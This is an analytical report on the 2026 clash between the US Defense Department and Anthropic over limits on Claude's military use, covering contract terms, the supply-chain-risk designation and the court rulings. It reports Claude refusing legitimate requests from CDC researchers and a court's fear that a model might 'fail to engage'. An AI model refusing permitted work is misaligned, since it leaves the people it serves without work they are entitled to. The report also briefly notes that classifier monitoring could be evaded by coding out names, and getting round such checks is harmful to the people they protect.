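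A lab can also build limits into its product by training the model to refuse certain requests or by running classifiers, programs that check requests and answers and can block them. The lab changes these limits by supplying a new model or updating the classifiers, and DOD or an integrator can add filters of its own. A blocked request fails immediately, so nobody has to discover a breach or go to court. But the software has only the information the user gives it. If an analyst pastes in a table of coordinates, a model may be unable to tell whether they belong to foreign soldiers or American commuters. Refusals can also stop legitimate work, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found.

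### The order of 9 January 2026

In autumn 2025, before it had a general policy, DOD told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. DOD, its contractors and its subcontractors could then use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the district court.

In the AI strategy he signed on 9 January 2026, Hegseth extended this demand to every supplier. The strategy (Department of War, 2026) requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which DOD buys AI services.

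The strategy orders a standard clause but does not give its wording. OpenAI's February agreement permits "all lawful purposes", while DOD's May announcement of the eight classified agreements refers to "lawful operational use". DOD was evidently still settling the wording company by company that spring, and the public terms do not show whether the under secretary produced a single text by July. In practice, the demand had become a condition of doing business. Michael said in August that DOD expected AI providers on military networks to permit all lawful purposes, according to NDTV Profit's *'Can't Use AI To Defend From Missile Attack'*. The order refers to contracts, but DOD made the same demand of labs with OTAs.

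Much of the strategy is about speed. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he wanted new models in military use within 30 days of their public release. He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The six senators objected that the strategy disregarded legal oversight and meaningful testing.

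### What counts as lawful

OpenAI's agreement lists the main sources of law for data on Americans. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs spying inside the United States to gather foreign intelligence. Executive Order 12333 sets rules for the intelligence agencies, and the Posse Comitatus Act limits the military's role in domestic law enforcement.

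US law has no general ban on autonomous weapons. The main rules are in DOD Directive 3000.09, which the department wrote for itself and last revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must normally review a weapon that can choose and attack targets on its own before DOD develops it, and again before troops use it. The directive exempts some defensive systems from these reviews, including human-supervised ones that protect bases and ships from sudden attack. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

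An "any lawful use" clause lets the military do whatever the law allows at the time. That permission would shrink if Congress banned the purchase of location data and grow if a president loosened Executive Order 12333, and the lab would have no say. The directive is an even weaker limit. DOD can revise it without Congress, and a government lawyer could argue that breaking a department policy is not unlawful, in which case a clause requiring only lawful use would not require the military to follow the directive. In his strategy, Hegseth also told CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it. In March, Michael said the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, according to WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026).

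### The February negotiation

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on two uses. Amodei (2026) named them on 26 February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

Amodei argued that surveillance law is out of date. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record reveals little, and people used to be too slow to combine millions of them, but an AI model can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. In his emails to Michael, Amodei added a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

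Amodei argued that frontier models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence. He supported the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine. He also said DOD had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research to make the models more reliable.

DOD's main argument was about who had the authority to decide how the model could be used. According to Breaking Defense, Michael said the country already had "a robust set of laws about surveillance" that had gone through the democratic process. He also pointed to existing regulations on autonomy. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that DOD's other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto. He gave the company until the evening of 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

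Michael also wanted a supplier that would not back out during a crisis. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, traces much of the ill feeling to early December, when Michael asked Amodei a hypothetical question about hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. Michael later said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders expected DOD to call them in real time for an exception to their limits. If that was their answer, it was a bad one, because in Michael's example of a Chinese missile, the military has 90 seconds to respond.

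A dispute over missile defence cannot have ended the talks, because Michael himself told Pirate Wires that Anthropic was amenable to automation in that area. The district court found no evidence that the company had sought a role in military decisions beyond its usage policy.

The last disagreement was over commercially bought data, according to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, which draws on reporting by the New York Times and the Atlantic. On the morning of 27 February, DOD was ready to delete phrases such as "as appropriate", which had weakened its promises in earlier drafts. By the afternoon the two sides were deadlocked over whether DOD could use Claude to analyse bulk data on Americans. Michael wanted permission to collect and process unclassified commercial data, including locations and browsing histories. Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency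 use Claude on classified material collected under FISA if DOD gave a binding guarantee that commercial data on Americans was off limits. DOD refused.

According to the news aggregator Coinlive, Amodei gave his staff a similar account, writing that late in the talks DOD had asked Anthropic to remove a clause about acquiring and analysing bulk data. He had a stake in the dispute, but OpenAI's agreement indirectly supports his account, because OpenAI announced extra terms on the same kind of data three days after the talks failed.

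The two sides may have been close to agreement by 4 March. That day, after DOD had decided to exclude Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Did Anthropic block more than two uses?

Michael has since described much wider restrictions. On CNBC on 20 November 2026, he said Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In August he had said the contract also barred using AI against a missile attack.

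Michael may well be right about the contract he first read. He took over DOD's AI work in August 2025 and began examining Anthropic's contracts then, before the company agreed to drop most of its restrictions. The district court's summary of the DOD policy gives examples of what the policy allowed, not a full list of what it banned. Anthropic's ordinary commercial policy was stricter still, and Michael could have meant that policy when he referred to the company's "terms of service".

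His account of the terms DOD rejected is misleading. The court treated it as undisputed that Anthropic had agreed to remove all its limits except those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February followed a discussion of those two uses. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare would still have affected some weapons development, since DOD could not have built Claude into a weapon that picks its own human targets. But it would not have stopped an engineer from using Claude to design a better radar.

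### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks on 28 February. The company says it will not allow its AI to be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. It claims the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

The contract language OpenAI published is weaker than this list. DOD may use the system for all lawful purposes. The ban on using it to "independently direct autonomous weapons" applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment, which is not obviously the same as human control, so DOD could argue that the ban covers very little. The limit on high-stakes decisions also applies only where existing rules already require a human's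 approval.

OpenAI's original wording on surveillance barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information", as consistent with the legal authorities it listed. A lawyer could argue that monitoring under any rule is not "unconstrained" and that information anyone can buy is not "private".

OpenAI added new terms on 2 March. They bar DOD from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and DOD accepts that this rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring with personal information it has bought. OpenAI also says DOD confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement. The amendment closes the most obvious gap but leaves some room for argument, because it covers only intentional surveillance and ties the ban to applicable law. DOD could claim that the ban covers only what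 the law already forbids, although the specific mention of bought data would then be almost pointless.

OpenAI relies more on its technical controls, and it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, including classifiers. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon, which its cloud-only agreement does not provide. That is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but a connected drone could receive a target that a model in a data centre had chosen. The cloud rule therefore makes the limit on autonomous weapons easier to enforce but does not replace it.

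These controls could also conflict with the contract. If OpenAI's classifier blocks a lawful DOD request, it is unclear from the published text whether OpenAI must allow it. DOD could cite the words "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI could cite its discretion over safeguards.

OpenAI says it can terminate the agreement if DOD breaks the terms. It also says that later changes in law or policy will not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. The published extract only partly supports this second claim. It gives a date for Directive 3000.09 in a sentence about testing, but does not say which version of the surveillance laws applies. The weapons ban refers only to "Department policy". Another clause may freeze the rules, but OpenAI has not quoted one.

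Anthropic's two limits were clearer, but it had no means of enforcing them, while OpenAI accepted looser wording and kept some technical control. In July, OpenAI restated all three of its limits and backed legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### Google, xAI and a worked example

*Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026) cites the BBC's account of Google's deal. The deal allows any lawful use, but excludes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, including target selection, unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". It is unclear whether the exception applies to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, the deal allows mass surveillance of Americans with human oversight.

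Less is known about xAI. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an official said in February that one of Anthropic's three rivals had agreed to its models being used for all lawful purposes on every network, but the official did not name the company. The senators wrote to Musk that xAI had reportedly agreed in principle to an "any lawful use" standard, and they mentioned no exceptions.

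Suppose a DOD security office buys a year of phone-location and browsing records for everyone in a city near a naval base. It asks a model to build a profile of each resident and pick out people who might threaten the base. If Amodei is right about the law, the office needs no warrant to buy the records. An intelligence unit would need a defined foreign intelligence purpose under the directives that OpenAI's contract cites, but that rule might not apply to a security office.

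| Terms | Could DOD do it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" with no exceptions | Yes, if DOD's lawyers find it lawful | The contract adds nothing to the law |
| Anthropic's final offer | No | It banned mass domestic surveillance and use of bought data on Americans |
| OpenAI, 28 February | Probably | Bought data may not be "private", and any internal rule might make the monitoring "constrained" |
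| OpenAI, 2 March | Probably not | The new terms cover deliberate monitoring with bought data |
| Google, as the BBC reported | Unclear | The exception for human oversight may apply |
| xAI, as the senators understood it | Yes, if DOD's lawyers find it lawful | They mentioned no exceptions |

A ban works only if somebody can detect a breach. Anthropic would not have seen the request, so it would have had to trust DOD to follow the contract or learn of a breach through a leak. OpenAI's classifiers might flag thousands of American addresses, but a breach would be harder to detect if the office replaced names and addresses with code numbers before using the model.

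The result changes if the office is investigating one employee it suspects of selling secrets. A ban on mass surveillance would not cover a single suspect, but OpenAI's March terms could, because they bar deliberate tracking of Americans at any scale. DOD would presumably reply that the ban does not apply to a lawful investigation.

### Should vendors keep limits?

One argument for leaving these decisions to the government is accountability, since voters can remove a president and members of Congress but not the head of an AI lab. If Anthropic may block surveillance it considers dangerous, another lab's owner may block help for an ally whose politics he dislikes. Planning would also be difficult if labs had different rules, especially if a lab could change its rules after the military had come to rely on its model. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for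 the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic's defenders can answer that a company that refuses a sale does not govern anyone. Amodei accepted that DOD could choose other contractors and offered to help it switch. The defenders' answer is convincing when DOD has several good suppliers. It was less convincing in February 2026, when Claude was the only model in the military's classified systems, although Amodei said the two exceptions had not held back its use there. Leaving the matter to "the government" can also mean leaving it to DOD, because no legislature voted for Directive 3000.09.

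The best argument for letting vendors limit how their models are used is that labs know how the models fail, and that secrecy weakens the usual checks on government. A court, for example, cannot rule on a surveillance programme that nobody outside DOD has heard of. The six senators put the final responsibility on Congress, but thought it reasonable for companies to keep safeguards until Congress acts.

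DOD can reasonably reply that a lab's expertise justifies warnings and tests, but not necessarily a veto. DOD knows far more about weapons than any lab does, and AI researchers have no special authority on political questions such as whether the government should buy Americans' location data. A lab's refusal may also change little, since DOD moved Maven's users to ChatGPT and Grok within months.

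The weapons limit is easier to defend as a temporary product warning than as a permanent rule. "Fully autonomous" covers both a laser that shoots down drones over a base and a machine that hunts people in a city, and a model might be reliable enough for one long before the other. Shared test results could settle much of the disagreement over the limit, so DOD's failure to take up Anthropic's offer of joint research is hard to justify.

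A model that profiles Americans accurately is more dangerous to their privacy than one that makes mistakes, so more testing would not settle the dispute over surveillance. Anthropic was right that its contract could cover a gap in the law, but the contract would apply only to Claude. A statute on the data DOD buys would bind the department whichever model it used, and a lab could not waive it to win a contract.

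## What happens when a vendor refuses

A defence ministry that cannot agree terms with an AI lab has four main options:

- **Walk away.** The ministry ends the agreement or lets it lapse, and does without the model.
- **Buy elsewhere.** It moves the work to another lab, which takes time if the new model is not yet on the right networks.
- **Compel the lab to supply.** In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers to direct private industry for national defence.
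- **Exclude the lab.** The ministry bars the lab from its contracts and can stop other contractors from using the lab's products in their work for it.

DOD had reason not to drop Anthropic in February 2026, because no other frontier model was in use on the military's classified networks. At a single meeting, DOD threatened both to force the company to comply and to exclude it, and then excluded it.

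### From ultimatum to designation

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said DOD would immediately declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it missed his deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. DOD would also stop the company from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he said, DOD might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. This account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

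The two threats were hard to reconcile. Although a product can be both essential and risky, a government that fears sabotage has little reason to force the suspected saboteur to keep supplying it. Using the Defense Production Act would also have raised a hard legal question. The government has often used the act to make companies fill military orders before other orders, but making a lab accept new terms, or retrain a model to refuse less, would have been a novel use that DOD never tested.

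Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave DOD and other agencies that already relied on it six months to stop, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted an order for DOD to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban would have stopped Amazon, a large defence supplier, from hosting Claude for civilian customers.

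The formal steps in the designation came the week after 27 February, the date news reports often give for it. Michael completed a four-page memo justifying the designation on 2 March. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received his letter on 4 March, the same day Michael emailed Amodei that they were close to a deal. On 5 March, DOD's chief information officer ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its brief that it did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

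Civilian agencies moved faster than DOD. GSA suspended Claude on USAi, its AI service for other agencies, on the same Friday, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. A State Department message told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission followed within days, and the agency that looks after US nuclear warheads issued stop-work orders. None of these agencies had been negotiating over autonomous weapons, but the president's order had turned a disagreement about one department's contract into a government-wide ban.

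### The two laws DOD used

Hegseth relied on two laws, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and section 4713 of title 41, which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). Each law has its own procedure for court challenges, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Year passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who may use it | The secretary of defense | Executive agencies |
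| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage an information technology product, maliciously add functions to it, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Findings required | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, plus an urgent national security interest if the agency acts before hearing the supplier |
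| Whom it binds | Suppliers and subcontractors for DOD's national security systems | Contractors and subcontractors working for the agency |
| Where a company can challenge it | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice, according to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* |
| Result for Anthropic | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

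Section 3252 also requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures DOD considered and why they would not work. DOD regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Neither law lets the secretary forbid contractors from doing any business with a company, and the government conceded in California that this part of Hegseth's post had no legal basis.

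The lawsuits produced different temporary rulings. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Civilian agencies could therefore use Claude again while DOD went on removing it. In early June, DOD refused Anthropic's request to reconsider, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026).

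### The California ruling

Lin ruled in August that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. Congress wrote the law to address adversaries who secretly tamper with systems, but Anthropic had openly argued over a contract. She found nothing in DOD's file to suggest that the company would sabotage its own model.

The government's account of the danger had also changed during the case. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic had explained that it could not access installed copies, he wrote only about the risk from future updates.

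DOD had skipped several required steps. Hegseth's six notices to congressional committees were identical, and none discussed a milder measure. Michael, DOD's negotiator with Anthropic, provided the risk assessment, although the regulations assigned it to the under secretary for intelligence. He said his office had taken over such assessments for AI in a reorganisation, but DOD had not changed the regulation. Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by acting before the company could see and answer the accusations.

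Her most serious finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. She relied partly on the insults in the two posts, such as Hegseth's "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memo was more damaging, because he wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic began behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and a company's press interviews are not evidence that its software is unsafe.

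The government won some points. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had violated the separation of powers, and she found no evidence that a few agencies, including the Federal Reserve, had taken part in the ban. Her ruling still allows DOD to use ordinary means to stop buying Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in FASCSA. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company manipulates a product when it trains restrictions into it, whatever its motive. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, on this reading, Congress cared about what a supplier does to a product, not why. The majority accepted that section 3252 probably requires a hostile motive because it refers to an adversary, so the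 two rulings' readings of the statutes are compatible.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Hegseth's decision had only to be reasonable, and that the judges resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was involved. They relied mainly on Claude's refusal of requests from government researchers and a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's conclusion that DOD could reasonably fear a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

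Both events are weak evidence about Claude on military networks. The refusals came from the commercial model at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In California, Michael's evidence about the operation was a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software supplier. Nobody there disputed that Amodei had told DOD before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

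Katsas also wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Anthropic could do so only in a new version of the model, which DOD can test and decline to install. Testing would not catch every refusal, so the majority's worry was reasonable, but it applies to any lab's model.

Anthropic argued that DOD could have ended its contracts without branding the company a security threat. The majority replied that ending them for the same stated reasons would have damaged Anthropic's reputation just as much. It also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude. On due process, the judges thought a chance to respond afterwards was enough, because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute.

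Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that it covers only subversive or deceptive acts. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list this way. She warned that a broader reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith. Her reading explains why Congress mentioned malice, which would be almost unnecessary under the majority's reading. The majority's best reply is that Congress used "adversary" and "subvert" in 2010 and chose broader words in 2018.

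### Whether DOD punished Anthropic for its speech

The two courts disagreed most directly about the First Amendment. Both accepted that Anthropic's public advocacy was protected speech and that the government had harmed the company, but they differed over whether the government had done so because of that speech.

Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the D.C. majority's reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years, and DOD still gave it a contract. DOD also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026. It designated Anthropic a supply chain risk only after he rejected the "all lawful uses" term. Henderson did not address what prompted the designation, because she had already found it unlawful under the statute.

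Michael's email of 4 March partly supports each court. DOD was apparently ready to sign with Anthropic a day after designating it, which suggests that the contract was the real issue, as the D.C. majority held. But signing a contract would not have stopped a saboteur, so the email also supports Lin's view that DOD did not really fear sabotage.

The courts were also judging different government actions. A failed negotiation explains why DOD would want Claude off its own systems, but not why the Treasury had to stop using it or why Hegseth told defence suppliers to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. The evidence of punishment is strongest for those wider measures, which the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing.

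On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Such requests rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with California. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

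### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

The D.C. Circuit stated in its April order that DOD had begun using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Claude's role in any particular operation is much less certain.

The overseas operation in the lawsuits was reportedly the Maduro raid of January 2026. Anthropic filed press reports in court that identified the operation, according to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState. These reports are evidence that Claude played some part, but they do not establish whether it helped plan the raid or only summarised documents.

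The main evidence that Claude was used in the Iran conflict is the Wall Street Journal's report about US Central Command. The military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. In that statement, the military did not confirm that Claude was one of the tools.

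If the Journal is right, DOD was using Claude to find targets in a war while calling its maker an unacceptable threat to national security. DOD could answer that it had no replacement ready and was removing Claude as fast as it safely could. That is a fair defence of the six-month transition, but it also means commanders trusted the installed copies with some of their most sensitive work.

### Removing Claude

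The 180 days ended on 1 September. Nine days later, Michael said the move of classified work was about 90 percent complete, and DOD expected to finish by October. He did not explain how DOD measured this, and the remaining tenth could include the systems that are hardest to change.

Contractors' obligations were less clear. The memo of 5 March applied the ban to all defence contracts and required officials to write it into current and future ones. In practice, the ban applies to a company through a standard clause, FAR 52.204-30, which forbids the use of excluded products "as part of the performance of the contract". DOD and larger contractors have also been sending companies forms on which to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products.

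Suppose a firm that makes radar parts uses Claude to write the radar's control software and to run its payroll program. If its contract contains the clause, the firm must stop using Claude for the control software. The payroll program is harder to classify, because it supports the contract only indirectly. The National Law Review predicts that some contractors will remove Anthropic's products entirely to avoid classifying each use.

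In California, government lawyers interpreted the section 3252 designation more narrowly. They said it would not stop a contractor from using Claude for other customers, or even from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Contractors can't safely rely on these assurances now, because they covered only section 3252 and the surviving designation rests on FASCSA.

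By 19 October, DOD had still not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contractor database, a step Steptoe describe as necessary for applying the ban broadly. DOD had also suggested that contractors could not use Claude on certain systems, even for work outside a government contract. Steptoe think this may go beyond what FASCSA allows.

### What the ban cost Anthropic

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

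These figures were forecasts that assumed all the measures would take effect, and the broadest ones lasted only a month before Lin suspended them. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled between February and May, and the D.C. majority cited a reported valuation of over $900 billion. Lin gave little weight to growth during her injunction because the injunction had removed much of the danger. She was right that this growth does not prove the original measures were harmless, but it does suggest that a company of Anthropic's size can survive losing DOD alone.

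It is unclear how many contracts Anthropic has lost. The Clearinghouse reports that DOD cancelled its contracts with the company after the designation, but in California the government argued that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

Anthropic's dealings with the rest of the government recovered quickly. It already had an agreement with GSA, announced in August 2025, to offer Claude to all three branches of government. On 17 April 2026, seven weeks after the president's order, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on the Mythos model. News outlets reported around then that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model and that NASA was already deploying it. Anthropic's civilian government sales have since grown, including through a deal on 27 October. The civilian government evidently does not treat the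 company as a saboteur. DOD can fairly say that its risks are different, because a refusal there could get soldiers killed, which is unlikely at NASA.

### Dependence on one supplier

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that DOD had many other vendors, but replacing Anthropic's models with theirs took months. In the meantime DOD depended on Anthropic's cooperation, which is presumably why the president threatened the company with prosecution if it did not help. The threat may have been unnecessary, since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help DOD switch.

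If DOD had already installed and tested a second model, it could have dropped Claude in weeks and would have had little need for either of its threats. Keeping a spare costs money, because someone has to connect it to military data and test each new version, but the cost looks modest compared with six months of emergency replacement during a war. Buying software that can run on several labs' models, as Maven can, also helps.

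DOD's best argument for a formal exclusion is that it got Claude mostly through other companies. Ending its own agreement with Anthropic would have left Claude in Palantir's products and many others. Lin pointed out that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. But those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, which may include much of what an AI lab sells. DOD could still have told its main contractors which models it would accept. Michael's memo did not mention the subcontractor problem, so the government's lawyers seem to have found this argument later.

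### Whether other vendors can still refuse

A vendor can legally turn down a contract with DOD, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it riskier to sell a product and then insist on limits. Every lab trains its models to refuse some requests, which counts as "manipulating" them in the majority's sense. That includes OpenAI, which kept control of its own safeguards. The National Law Review adds that a cloud company that can cut off a customer for not paying could also meet the definition.

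The secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work. Courts are unlikely to question those findings closely if they follow the D.C. majority, which accepted a "clean break" as reason enough. Thayer argued that the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty that a vendor's limits create in military operations. Many others in the industry and the military disagreed. The court's opinion lists 15 outside briefs for Anthropic, including ones from former service secretaries and from employees of OpenAI and Google, and only Thayer's for the government.

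It is hard to tell how far the designation has frightened other labs into accepting DOD's terms. Eight companies accepted "lawful operational use" in the May agreements for classified networks, two months after the designation. But xAI had agreed to classified use on 23 February, the day before Hegseth's ultimatum, so at least one lab needed no threat. The designation probably matters more to smaller firms. Anthropic had billions of dollars in other revenue and could pay for two lawsuits at once, whereas a start-up that sells mainly to the military could go bankrupt before a court ruled.

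Stating limits early would not necessarily protect a vendor either. Anthropic's terms for DOD included its two bans from the beginning, and DOD still cleared the company and signed an agreement with it. DOD changed its position in autumn 2025, when the military already depended on Claude.

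## How contract terms become general rules

Anthropic lost DOD's business over a contract term that it could have avoided by selling to someone else. Avoiding a term is much harder when every agency asks for it. An agency's wish can become a standard requirement in a few steps. The president signs an order about what agencies should buy, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turns it into instructions. Procurement officials then write a model clause, and contracting officers put it into contracts. The contractor passes the clause on to its suppliers (known as flow-down). If a lab then finds it cheaper to build one product than to build a separate version for the government, the government's requirement ends up in the product that everyone uses.

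*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), an article in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes OMB's AI memos as "intermediate instruments" that turn broad principles into structures and procedures. Much of the policy takes shape at this stage. An order that models must be "neutral" has little effect until an official decides what a vendor has to hand over and what happens if it doesn't.

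### From the "woke AI" order to DOD's templates

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that set two principles for the language models agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it should not slant its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

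OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (memo M-26-04, 11 December 2025) explains how to put this into contracts. It requires terms on both principles in every new solicitation for a language model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. They should also amend existing contracts, where practicable, before using an option to extend them.

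The memo mostly requires vendors to provide documents. An agency must ask for the lab's acceptable use policy, a summary of how the lab trained and tested the model, guides for users and a channel for complaints. For some uses, it can also ask about the model's standing instructions, its content filters, the results of bias tests and any changes the lab made to satisfy a foreign government. OMB advises agencies not to demand the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model.

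Agencies should label these requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which gives the paperwork legal force. An agency can then end the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) warns that the label could also expose a vendor to liability under the False Claims Act, under which a company that knowingly bills the government falsely can owe triple damages.

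Hickok (2026) criticised the memo in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism is well founded, because an agency can meet the minimum requirements with documents the lab wrote about its own model. An agency may run its own tests, but OMB does not require it to.

DOD issued its templates in October 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline for new policies. According to MeriTalk, they include standard wording for solicitations and contracts, and advice on which documents to request. A contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice of an apparent violation. The guidance also covers subcontractors that help provide the AI. John Tenaglia, who heads DOD's contracting policy office, wrote that compliance with the order and OMB's memo was mandatory, but he let DOD's offices adapt the wording to the complexity and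 risk of each purchase.

Suppose an Army historian asks a chatbot on GenAI.mil what caused a war and thinks the answer is slanted. She reports it, and a contracting officer notifies the company that holds the contract, which has three weeks to reply. The company might answer that historians disagree, or change the model's standing instructions. If the company is a reseller, it would first have to get an explanation from the lab, and OMB acknowledges that this depends on the lab's willingness to cooperate.

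M-26-04 covers the military departments but exempts national security systems. These include systems that hold classified information, support intelligence work or direct military forces, but not routine administrative systems such as payroll. Maven is therefore exempt, while much of the office work on GenAI.mil is probably covered. OMB still encourages agencies to apply the principles to exempt systems.

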